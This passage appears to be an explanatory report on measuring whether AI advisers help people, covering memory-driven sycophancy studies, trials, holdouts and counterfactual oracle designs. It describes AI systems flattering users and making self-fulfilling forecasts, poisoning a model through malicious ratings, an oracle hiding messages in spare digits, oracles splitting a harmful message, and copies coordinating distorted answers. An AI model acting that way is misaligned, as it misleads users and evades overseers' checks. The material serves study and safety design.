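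Developers can also make such influence less likely by checking for harm as they go. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live test of a conversational model trained on users' behaviour. The model's reward combined long-term signs of welfare with signs of attachment, so that keeping users was not enough. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the test.

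### Memory as a channel

Every experiment described so far changed a model's weights, but a chatbot's memory notes can adapt it to one person without any training. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure her colds, and the chatbot explains that they don't. If the software saves only "finds antibiotics help with colds", the chatbot starts the next conversation with a note of her mistaken belief and no record of the correction.

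Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a simulated user holds a plausible misconception, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer after answering correctly without any context.

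| Questions | No context | Full earlier conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.0 | 5.7 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 18.1 |
| Science and medicine | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The same conversation did far more harm when condensed into a few notes than when kept in full. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the condensing step, which keeps the user's claim but tends to lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep kept more of the assistant's side, and criticism cut its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. The problem was smaller when the system also condensed the assistant's replies or saved a summary of the whole conversation.

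Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user admitted the mistake. When the user had been right and the model had first answered wrongly, memory led the model to the correct answer in 72–87% of moral cases. Memory thus pulls the model towards the user's recorded view, whether that view is right or wrong.

The conversations were artificial, but a study with real users had similar results. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and had another model judge whether the answers found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile condensed from the history raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for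 Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after long artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student, so personal knowledge doesn't explain the whole effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more carefully, testing 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented people. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Another person's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly lowered inappropriate agreement. Turning memory off doesn't eliminate sycophancy. In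 *PersistBench* (2026), five models still failed about 30% of sycophancy tests without memory, although the automated judge could see the stored beliefs in both conditions and may have counted some chance matches as failures.

Long contact does not always make a chatbot more accommodating. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used conversations to infer how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 was the only system with four weeks of data. Over that time it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, but when the distress concerned the user's own inner state, it increasingly set limits or suggested outside help.

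Agreeing with a user's belief becomes influence only if the advice helped to create that belief. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a user's tiredness comes from a food intolerance. If she accepts this, the software records the intolerance as a fact about her, and later advice builds on it. This can happen without any reward, because the notes tend to contain whatever the user came to accept, and probably nobody but the user will ever read them. The experiments show that stored beliefs change the advice, but they did not follow people long enough to show how far the advice then changes their beliefs. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to ignore, limit, update or use a memory. This is harder than remembering accurately, because an accurate record of a mistaken belief can still mislead.

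### Ratings that plant false content

Notes about one user normally affect only that user, but training on ratings changes the model for everyone, so outsiders can influence people they have never met. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate answers could plant content in a model later trained on those ratings. The planted content included facts about an invented animal, fake financial news and insecure programming habits, which the models then reproduced in answer to ordinary questions.

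In these experiments, the effect of malicious ratings depended mostly on their number, not their share of the total. Malicious ratings all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings concern other things and do little to push it back. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer checking only for lost ability would have missed the problem.

The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two given answers. When it wrote open-ended answers, it still often produced the insecure code, but it seldom stated false facts unless malicious ratings made up a very large part of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it could already do than to make it accept a new fact. They tested small open models and could not examine the private safeguards of commercial ones, but they reported their findings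 to major developers.

The referral adviser would be exposed to this if the clinic put it on a public website and let its developer train it on visitors' ratings. A seller of a useless remedy might then be able to change its advice without breaking into the system, just by giving high ratings to answers that favored the remedy. Patients who later read the advice would have no sign that a stranger had shaped it.

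## Measuring from outside whether advice helped

People can find out whether advice helps without letting the adviser learn from the result. The clinic's staff could follow patients up, compare those who got advice with similar patients who did not, and leave the adviser's weights, notes and wording unchanged. Because no score would go back to the adviser, the measurement would not push it toward soothing patients. The hard part is finding groups of patients that differ only in whether they got the advice.

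### A randomised trial and its price

In a randomised trial, the software randomly shows or withholds the advice for each patient, with even odds. A month later, someone phones every patient, including those who ignored the advice, to ask whether they have recovered. Because chance decided who got advice, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including whatever the form does not record.

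Suppose 50% of patients recover within the month without advice and 53% with it. That is 300 more recoveries in every 10,000 patients, but in a small trial luck could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two recovery rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. The formula gives about 4,350 people per group, and a common correction for counting people in whole numbers raises this to about 4,400. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take four times as many people, while detecting a gain of 10 points would take only about 400 per group. Everyday advice probably brings small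 gains, because most headaches and rashes clear up anyway.

The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the comparator, along with the population, treatment and outcome, as part of any complete statement of what a trial estimates. Most people who want advice would otherwise search the web, ask a friend or open another chatbot, so comparing a new adviser with no advice would overstate what it adds.

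### Following advice and benefiting from it

Patients' reports that they followed the advice don't show that it helped, though they would be easier to collect than evidence of recovery. The best evidence for this is the British trial of GPT-4o, in which people followed advice on personal problems more often than advice on hobbies (75.6% against 59.5%) but felt no better for it two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, at similar rates in every group, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

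Giving the model personal details made people a little readier to follow its advice. It also left them feeling slightly better at follow-up than people who got unpersonalised advice, but no better than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal details probably offset the negative effect of dwelling on a problem rather than bringing a real benefit.

Comparing followers with non-followers misleads even when people judge the advice itself. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, followers answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than non-followers, but the gap was almost identical in the hobby group, which got advice on things like games and crafts. The researchers could randomise who got which conversation, but not who acted on it. Besides being readier to change, followers may report both following the advice and feeling better because they believe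 the study expects it, and self-reports cannot separate the two explanations.

Uptake also varied with factors that have little to do with the quality of the advice. People followed advice more often when it was surprising and, in an exploratory analysis, when the model had flattered them. They did not follow high-stakes advice any less, and more than 60% acted on it. A developer who rewarded uptake might therefore make an adviser more flattering but no more useful.

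The control group also helps avoid blaming the chatbot for harm it didn't cause. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, which would look alarming in a survey of chatbot users. The rate was about the same in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. However, the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and a single filtered conversation is weak evidence about heavy users or people in crisis.

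### People who get the offer but don't use it

Outside paid studies, many people don't use an AI adviser when offered one. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues offered a chatbot to a random half of certain doctors' patients before their appointments at a large Chinese public hospital. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits, and only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot.

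Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of the British followers, since users were younger, more often male and more often new to the hospital. Chen and colleagues instead compared everybody who got the offer with everybody who did not, which gives the intent-to-treat effect. They then divided by the share who used the chatbot:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in outcomes between the groups}}{\text{difference in use between the groups}}$$

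The offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Dividing by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points among the patients who used the chatbot. The offer also raised diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, or 16 points among those who used the chatbot. The guidelines on randomised trials recommend reporting both figures because they are useful for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the smaller figure, while a patient deciding whether to use it would be more interested in the larger.

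The division is valid only if access affects outcomes solely through use and makes no one less likely to use the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) states both assumptions for an experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. At the hospital, the offer alone might have prompted some patients to think harder about their symptoms in the waiting room. If that changed what they asked the doctor for, the formula would count the change as an effect of using the chatbot.

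The same arithmetic also works for testing an adviser that anyone can open at home. The clinic cannot forbid patients to use a public chatbot, but it can text a random half of them to suggest it. Suppose 30% of those who get the message use the chatbot, compared with 10% of the others, and the two groups' recovery rates are 50.9% and 50.3%. The effect of use is then 0.6/0.2, or 3 percentage points. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) explains that this method, randomised encouragement, identifies the effect only for compliers, here the patients who used the chatbot because of the message. The method gives no estimate for those who would have used it anyway or those who never would.

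An encouragement trial also needs many more people than a trial in which everybody uses the adviser. The difference between the groups is only a fifth as large as the effect of use, so the trial needs 25 times as many people, or about 110,000 per group. With the Chinese hospital's 17% take-up, detecting a 3-point effect on users would take about 35 times as many.

Chen and colleagues had good data on what happened but could not say whether the patients were better off. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, and patients with access to it received fewer antibiotics and more tests. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability. Fewer antibiotics may be an improvement in a system that overprescribes them, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients with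 access were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference close to the margin of error. Those who did not return may have recovered or gone elsewhere. Patients with access were also less satisfied with the visit. In the following months they still had more tests, but the fall in prescriptions faded.

A doctor who sees many patients prepared by a chatbot might start treating all patients differently, which would make the comparison less reliable. To check for this, the team also randomly chose some doctors whose patients were never offered the chatbot. Patients without the chatbot received similar care from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign of this effect.

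### Better decisions in Nairobi, similar recoveries

AI Consult is probably the most thoroughly studied AI adviser in use. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o. It reads the medical record as a clinician writes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI that OpenAI funded, covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. It compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had given to a random half of its clinicians.

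A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed records from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. They gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, and everyone with the tool who answered the survey said it had improved the care they gave.

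The patients' reports showed no clear difference. When Penda called them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,000 answers per group, and the study had fewer than 8,000 because about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

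Two of the study's other measures show how a plausible outcome can mislead. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that counted these departures as failures would reward needless antibiotics. When language models graded the records instead of doctors, the measured fall in treatment errors was about 20% rather than 13%. A language model had been checking the notes of clinicians with AI Consult as they wrote, so the grading models may have favoured those notes partly because they contained what such models look for. The doctors on the panel also saw only the notes, and may to a lesser extent have rewarded better documentation as well as better care.

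A randomised trial with patients' health as its main outcome, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed a few days later. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The team randomised the 103 clinicians rather than the patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool will still know it when treating the next patient. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The team therefore planned for one and a half times as many patients as it would otherwise have needed. Researchers who did not know which group patients were in telephoned them after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of doctors judged which cases were treatment failures, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis or an emergency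 admission.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI group but only 401 of the others. Both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

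The trial was designed to detect a large effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and could not rule out a modest one. Too few patients were hospitalised or died to compare the groups (14 with the tool and 17 without), and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients. The organisers decided not to extend the trial. As in the earlier study, they found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. Antibiotic costs were also about 15 US cents lower per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model.

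A trial like this measures the adviser together with the people who use it. A panel that reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57% partly. In Penda's earlier study, too, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as those without it, until managers began coaching them and sharing each clinician's record. So a weak result may mean that the advice was poor, that people did not act on it, or that acting on it made little difference to illnesses that mostly pass within two weeks.

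### An average that hides winners and losers

An adviser can also change people's lives while its average effect is close to zero. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, partly so that both groups would feel helped and be equally tempted to report good news. The guide seems to have had little other effect, since only one participant mentioned it when describing changes to the business. The team asked the owners about their revenues and profits four times over the next two months, and 97% answered every time.

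The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. Owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The researchers planned this split before seeing the results, which makes it more credible than a pattern found by searching the data afterward. However, the figures changed between versions of the paper.

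Both kinds of owner asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something because of them. They differed in which suggestions they chose from the nearly two dozen the average owner received. According to the team's article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weaker owners more often acted on generic advice to cut prices and spend on advertising, which can eat into a thin margin. Stronger ones picked ideas that fitted their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Uptake was therefore about the same in both groups, although the advice had opposite effects on them.

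Other trials have found that AI helps weaker workers most. In one, described in *Verified, not generated* (2026), an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support agents raised novices' productivity most. *Verified, not generated* suggests that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise the weaker ones lack, or when its output is reliably good, and widens the gap when users must decide what to accept. If that is right, AI advisers risk widening the gap, because they leave the decision to the user. But this explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested it by varying only who decides.

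Looking for such splits requires even more people in a trial. If half the patients are old and half young, detecting a 3-point difference in benefit between the two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting a 3-point benefit overall. A clinic that can run only one trial may do best to name in advance the one or two groups it most fears harming.

### A standing holdout

A trial tests one version of an adviser during one period, so its results go out of date. A standing holdout withholds advice from a small random share of cases for as long as the adviser is in use. This can distinguish between explanations that fit the ordinary records equally well. Suppose the adviser estimates a 40% risk of illness for a group of patients, and only 20% fall ill after receiving advice. If 40% of similar patients in the holdout fall ill, the advice is probably preventing illness. If 20% of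 them do, the illness has become rarer and the estimates are too high.

A small holdout deprives fewer people of advice but takes longer to show whether the advice helped. With 5% of patients in the holdout, detecting the rise from 50% to 53% requires about 2,300 people without advice, compared with 4,400 in an even split, but it also requires about 44,000 people with advice. A clinic with 1,000 patients a month would need nearly four years, instead of about nine months.

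The software can keep running silently for people in the holdout. Penda ran AI Consult in the background for clinicians who couldn't see it and logged the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare the two groups in only those visits where the tool gave, or would have given, an urgent (red) warning. In visits with a red warning about the diagnosis, the rate of diagnostic errors was 31.5% lower among clinicians who could see the tool. This was about twice the reduction across all visits, although the estimate was less precise because there were fewer visits.

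Those logs also show the risk of a holdout. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician without the tool, and the logs contained several red warnings that nobody had seen. An infant also died in the group with the tool, where warnings were not yet reliably visible, so one case proves little about what the tool would have changed. Still, a clinic should decide beforehand which warnings it will never withhold, and use the holdout to test only the rest. In the later trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping, which seems a reasonable minimum for medical advice. Withholding a chatbot's suggestions about hobbies would not need such a board. Measurement alone is a good reason to have a holdout, though it can also supply training data.

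### Reusing advice already given

A clinic that has a log of past advice and outcomes can sometimes estimate how a new version of its adviser would do before anyone uses it. The log must come from an adviser that chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. Let $x$ be a patient's details, $a$ the advice that the patient got, and $r$ the result, with 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Write $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the old adviser's probability of giving that advice to that patient and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the new one's. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new adviser's recovery rate is the mean of $r$ times the ratio of the two:

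$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the old adviser randomly told 80% of patients to wait a week and 20% to phone the next day. The new one would tell all younger patients to wait and all older patients to phone.

| Patients | Advice | $\mu$ | Cases | Recovered | $\pi$ | Weight $\pi/\mu$ | Recovered × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
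| Younger | Wait | 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 1 | 1.25 | 400 |
| Younger | Phone | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older | Wait | 0.8 | 400 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older | Phone | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 5 | 300 |

The weighted recoveries add up to 700 for 1,000 patients, so the new adviser should reach a 70% recovery rate, compared with the 62% who actually recovered. The 100 older patients told to phone each count five times because they stand in for all 500 older patients. Similar weighting is used to correct records for preventive treatment, but there the probabilities must be estimated from doctors' notes, which may leave out the doctors' real reasons. Here the probabilities are known exactly because the software made the choice. Patients could still ignore the advice, and the estimate includes the effect of that.

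The estimate is unreliable when the old adviser rarely gave the advice in question. If it had told only 1% of older patients to phone, about five patients would have received that advice. Each would have a weight of 100, so a single recovery would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

The method fails completely for advice that the old adviser never gave. If the old adviser had told every older patient to wait, none of its logged advice to them would match the new adviser's, so they would add nothing to the sum. The estimate would be 40%, although the true figure is still 70%. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that the error equals the reward expected from the missing advice, here half the patients times a 60% recovery rate, or 30 percentage points. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026)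 gives the extreme case, in which the log contains none of the new adviser's choices. The estimate is then always zero, and because it never varies, a developer who checked only its precision would think it excellent.

Avoiding this requires full support, which *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) defines as the old adviser having had some chance of giving every piece of advice that the new one might give to the same kind of patient. An adviser with a fixed rule, such as referring everyone at 30% or more, fails this condition because it always gives the same kind of patient the same advice. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) partly solves the problem by using cases close to the threshold. Patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike but get opposite advice, so comparing them shows what the advice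 does for patients near the threshold, but not what referral would do for a patient at 10%.

The problem is worse for chatbots. They seldom write the same answer twice, so almost every answer from a new version would be missing from the log. A developer could group answers by what they recommend, such as "see a doctor today" or "wait", and weight the groups. But that assumes the wording makes no difference, which is false for the clinic's two ways of telling people to stay at home.

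### When outcomes arrive late

The Penda trial measured outcomes for 14 days, which its researchers say may have been too short to capture later benefits. Advice about a career, a diet or blood pressure may take years to show results, by which time the developer will have replaced the adviser several times. Evaluators therefore look for an early measure that predicts the outcome they care about.

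One method, the surrogate index, uses past records to predict the late outcome from early ones. Suppose that in the clinic's old records, 90% of patients who felt better after two weeks were well a year later, as were 60% of the rest. In a new trial, advice raises the share who feel better after two weeks from 70% to 80%. The predicted share who are well after a year rises from 81% to 84%, so the clinic can estimate a gain of 3 points without waiting a year.

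*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this. The surrogacy assumption is that, once the prediction from early measurements is known, the late outcome no longer depends on whether the person got the treatment. Advice to take a strong painkiller breaks this assumption, because patients feel better at two weeks but are no healthier after a year. Advice that persuades people to treat their blood pressure breaks it in the opposite direction, because the benefit does not show until after two weeks. The comparability assumption, which drift can break, is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the new trial as in the old records.

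Internet companies have the most experience with stand-ins, because they run thousands of short experiments and want to know the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that decisions made after two weeks of Netflix's experiments would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time, and argues that testing more ideas quickly is worth the occasional mistake. It was often hard to find better stand-ins than simple ones, such as the early value of the same measure.

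These results may not carry over to advice. The companies usually measure long-run outcomes by something like how many people still use the product, not whether it did them good, and two months is a short time in which to judge a career change. The known reversals also mostly involve the quality of content, which is the closest thing on these platforms to the quality of advice. When Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a holdout group. Similarly, people might enjoy a flattering adviser for weeks before its advice let them down.

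Early measurements can also make advice look worse than it is. In the British trial, a developer who judged the advice by well-being straight after the conversation would have concluded that it did harm, because the dip in well-being had not yet passed. The error ratings at Penda are also only a proxy for patients' health. Fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that they may, but the trials have not yet shown this.

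Basing a stand-in on past records is risky even when there are plenty of them, because people who are active or healthy early on tend to stay so for reasons unrelated to the product. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on such records misjudged the long-term effect, sometimes even its direction. The workshop's participants generally preferred stand-ins learned from past experiments that had run long enough to show the real outcome, though few companies have enough such experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for checking the stand-ins. For the clinic, that could mean telephoning a few hundred trial patients again after a year to find out whether the ones who felt better at two weeks were the ones who stayed well.

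## Learning only from cases the advice did not touch

An adviser that never receives outcomes cannot learn to steer people, but it will also keep returning 22% because it has no way to learn about the new infection. One compromise is to let it learn only from cases in which nobody saw its answer. The answer cannot have changed those outcomes, so the adviser can raise its score only by becoming more accurate.

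### An answer that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will become worthless, investors and customers may abandon the company and make the prediction come true.

In their design, the counterfactual oracle, the system produces an answer and the software then draws a random number. Usually people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens next. In a small share of cases, say 5%, the software erases the answer before anyone reads it, keeping only a sealed copy. When the outcome arrives, a simple program compares it with the copy and awards a score. Let $a$ be the answer, $y$ the outcome and $S$ the score, and let $\mathbf{1}_E$ be 1 if the software erased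 the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}_E \cdot S(a, y)$$

and its expected value for a given answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(a, y) \mid E] = 0.05 \times \mathbb{E}[S(a, y_{\text{unread}})]$$

Here $y_{\text{unread}}$ is the outcome when nobody reads the answer, so it does not depend on $a$. The factor 0.05 does not depend on $a$ either, so the best answer is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

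In the clinic's preventive score example, 40 of 100 patients fall ill without treatment and 20 with it. If doctors who see no estimate don't treat, and estimates are scored as 1 minus the squared error, an estimate of $p$ earns $0.05 \times [0.76 - (p - 0.4)^2]$ on average, which is highest at 40%. Ordinary scoring favoured 30%, the lowest estimate that still got patients treated, and ordinary retraining swung between 40% and 20%. With erasure the estimate stays at 40%. Doctors who read it treat their patients, and only 20 fall ill, so the forecast turns out wrong because treatment prevented the other cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

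Learning this way is slow because only about 500 of 10,000 questions become learning cases. If one patient in ten belongs to the group at 22%, that group supplies 50 of the 500. The standard error of its observed illness rate is then about 6 percentage points, which is barely small enough to tell 22% from 35%.

The safety argument depends on separating the cases where people read the system's answer from the cases it learns from. In the causal diagrams of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the system can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from using its answers to influence the world. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano has the random choice of learning cases made after the system answers. If the system cannot predict that choice, its behaviour on learning cases can't differ systematically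 from its behaviour on the rest. Christiano thinks this is overkill for most present systems, but useful as a model of a robust solution.

The person recording the outcome must not have seen the adviser's answer either, because a nurse who knows that the estimate was 40% may question the patient more closely than one who doesn't.

Armstrong returned to the design in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), which describes a version that needs no reward. The system predicts the next observation from the record so far, and a marker in the record shows when an answer was erased. People ask for the prediction that would be best if the marker were present. They can also ask for the best prediction without the marker and compare the two. A large gap is a sign that reading the answer would change the outcome.

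*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a later variant in which the erasures are imaginary. The system plans in a model of the world where nobody reads its answer, but real users can always read it. The answers are only as good as the model, and there are no real unread cases to check the model against.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits how much information an answer can contain. The system picks its answer from a list that people drew up beforehand. A choice among 8 options carries 3 bits, since $2^3 = 8$, which is too few for a persuasive essay. A whole-number percentage carries under 7 bits. A percentage with ten decimal places carries about 40, and a capable system could in principle hide a message in the unneeded digits.

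Splitting a long answer between several oracles can defeat the limit on answer length. If people get 5 bits of a 10-bit answer from each of two oracles and can check only the whole, each oracle might supply half of a harmful message. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The design therefore suits questions that break into parts whose answers can be checked separately.

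A short answer can still do harm. The clinic's choice between listing warning signs and telling patients not to worry is a single bit, yet with the reassuring message, 30 more ill patients in every 1,000 were sent home without timely care. The prediction "The bank will fail" is also a single bit and can also do harm. Limiting the length of answers rules out elaborate manipulation, but the clinic relies on whoever wrote the list of answers to prevent other harms.

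### Other answers that people did read

Erasing one answer doesn't help much if people read another like it. Suppose a bank will survive unless a published forecast says it will collapse. Such a forecast makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. Two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, and each independently erases 5% of its answers. If both oracles predict collapse, then whenever one company erases its answer, there is a 95% chance that depositors read the other. Each oracle is therefore right in 95% of the cases it learns from. They would always be right if both predicted survival, but an oracle that switched alone would be wrong in 95% of the cases it learns from.

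Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates the same problem with two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. Each oracle in effect predicts the consequences of the other's forecast, and the two can settle only on a self-fulfilling answer. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that the companies could avoid this by using one shared random draw to decide when to withhold their answers. In the bank example, if both answers are withheld together, depositors read neither, the bank survives and both systems learn that it does. But this would require coordination among rival companies and any newspaper or analyst with enough influence to start a run.

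Training an oracle to predict a world without oracles would remove the problem, but there are no outcomes from such a world to train it on. Rubi and Johannes suggest that the system instead predict what would happen if a much simpler program with fixed probabilities had answered in its place. This avoids having to imagine a world where people have stopped looking for forecasts, but someone still has to choose the simple program.

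People may also undo an erasure by asking again. Of the 500 erased questions, 475 would get a readable answer on the second attempt, leaving 25 cases that the advice didn't touch. A clinic can block repeat questions in its own software, but it can't stop a patient from opening another chatbot. Another suggestion is to have the system assume that every repeat will be erased too. All three of three attempts would be erased for about one question in 8,000, so the system would be basing all its answers on a situation that almost never occurs.

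### Rewards beyond the current question

The argument for erasure assumes that the system tries to maximise only its score on the current question. If it instead tried to maximise its accuracy over all future questions, it could gain by giving a worse answer now that led people to ask easier questions later. Erasure would not prevent this, because people read 95% of the answers.

Armstrong replies to this objection that the designer sets the reward and can confine it to one question at a time. Critics answer that a system trained on such a reward may still come to pursue something broader. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training is more likely to produce short-sighted systems, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for this, because the two kinds of system would behave alike on the training data. They also worry about systems that treat their own choice as evidence of what their copies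 will choose. Such a system might give a distorted answer because, if its copies do the same, they all benefit.

These worries concern systems far more strategic than a risk score, but a simpler form of the problem needs no strategy. Krueger's experiments showed that choosing among copies of a program by their long-run scores rewards lasting influence, even when each copy trains on one round at a time. A company could erase 5% of its chatbot's answers and train only on those cases, then bring the problem back by releasing whichever version users return to most.

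### What an unread recommendation cannot show

Erasure withholds advice that may be good. A clinic could exempt its most urgent warnings, but then it would never learn whether those warnings were right. For example, if it never erased estimates above 60%, the adviser could keep overestimating those patients' risk indefinitely.

The more basic limit is that erasure works for forecasts and not for recommendations. When nobody reads a 40% estimate, the patient's later health is evidence about that estimate. When nobody reads "take this drug", the patient's later health is evidence about patients who were not told to take it. Write $y(a)$ for the outcome if the patient gets recommendation $a$, and $y(0)$ for the outcome if the patient gets none. Usefulness depends on the difference,

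$$\mathbb{E}[\,y(a) - y(0)\,]$$

and an erased case reveals only $y(0)$. If the reward is the patient's recovery, then a sound recommendation and a dangerous one earn exactly the same in the erased cases. In the terms of partial monitoring, the signal is blank and the game is hopeless.

Christiano's version gets around this by scoring the adviser's answer against a person's judgement instead of an outcome. In a random 5% of cases, a doctor decides what to recommend without seeing the adviser's answer, so the adviser can't persuade the doctor. Training then moves the adviser's answers closer to the doctor's recommendations. The adviser can learn to advise as well as the doctor does, but it will also learn the doctor's mistakes, and it won't find out whether its advice or the doctor's helped patients.

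### Choosing at random among approved recommendations

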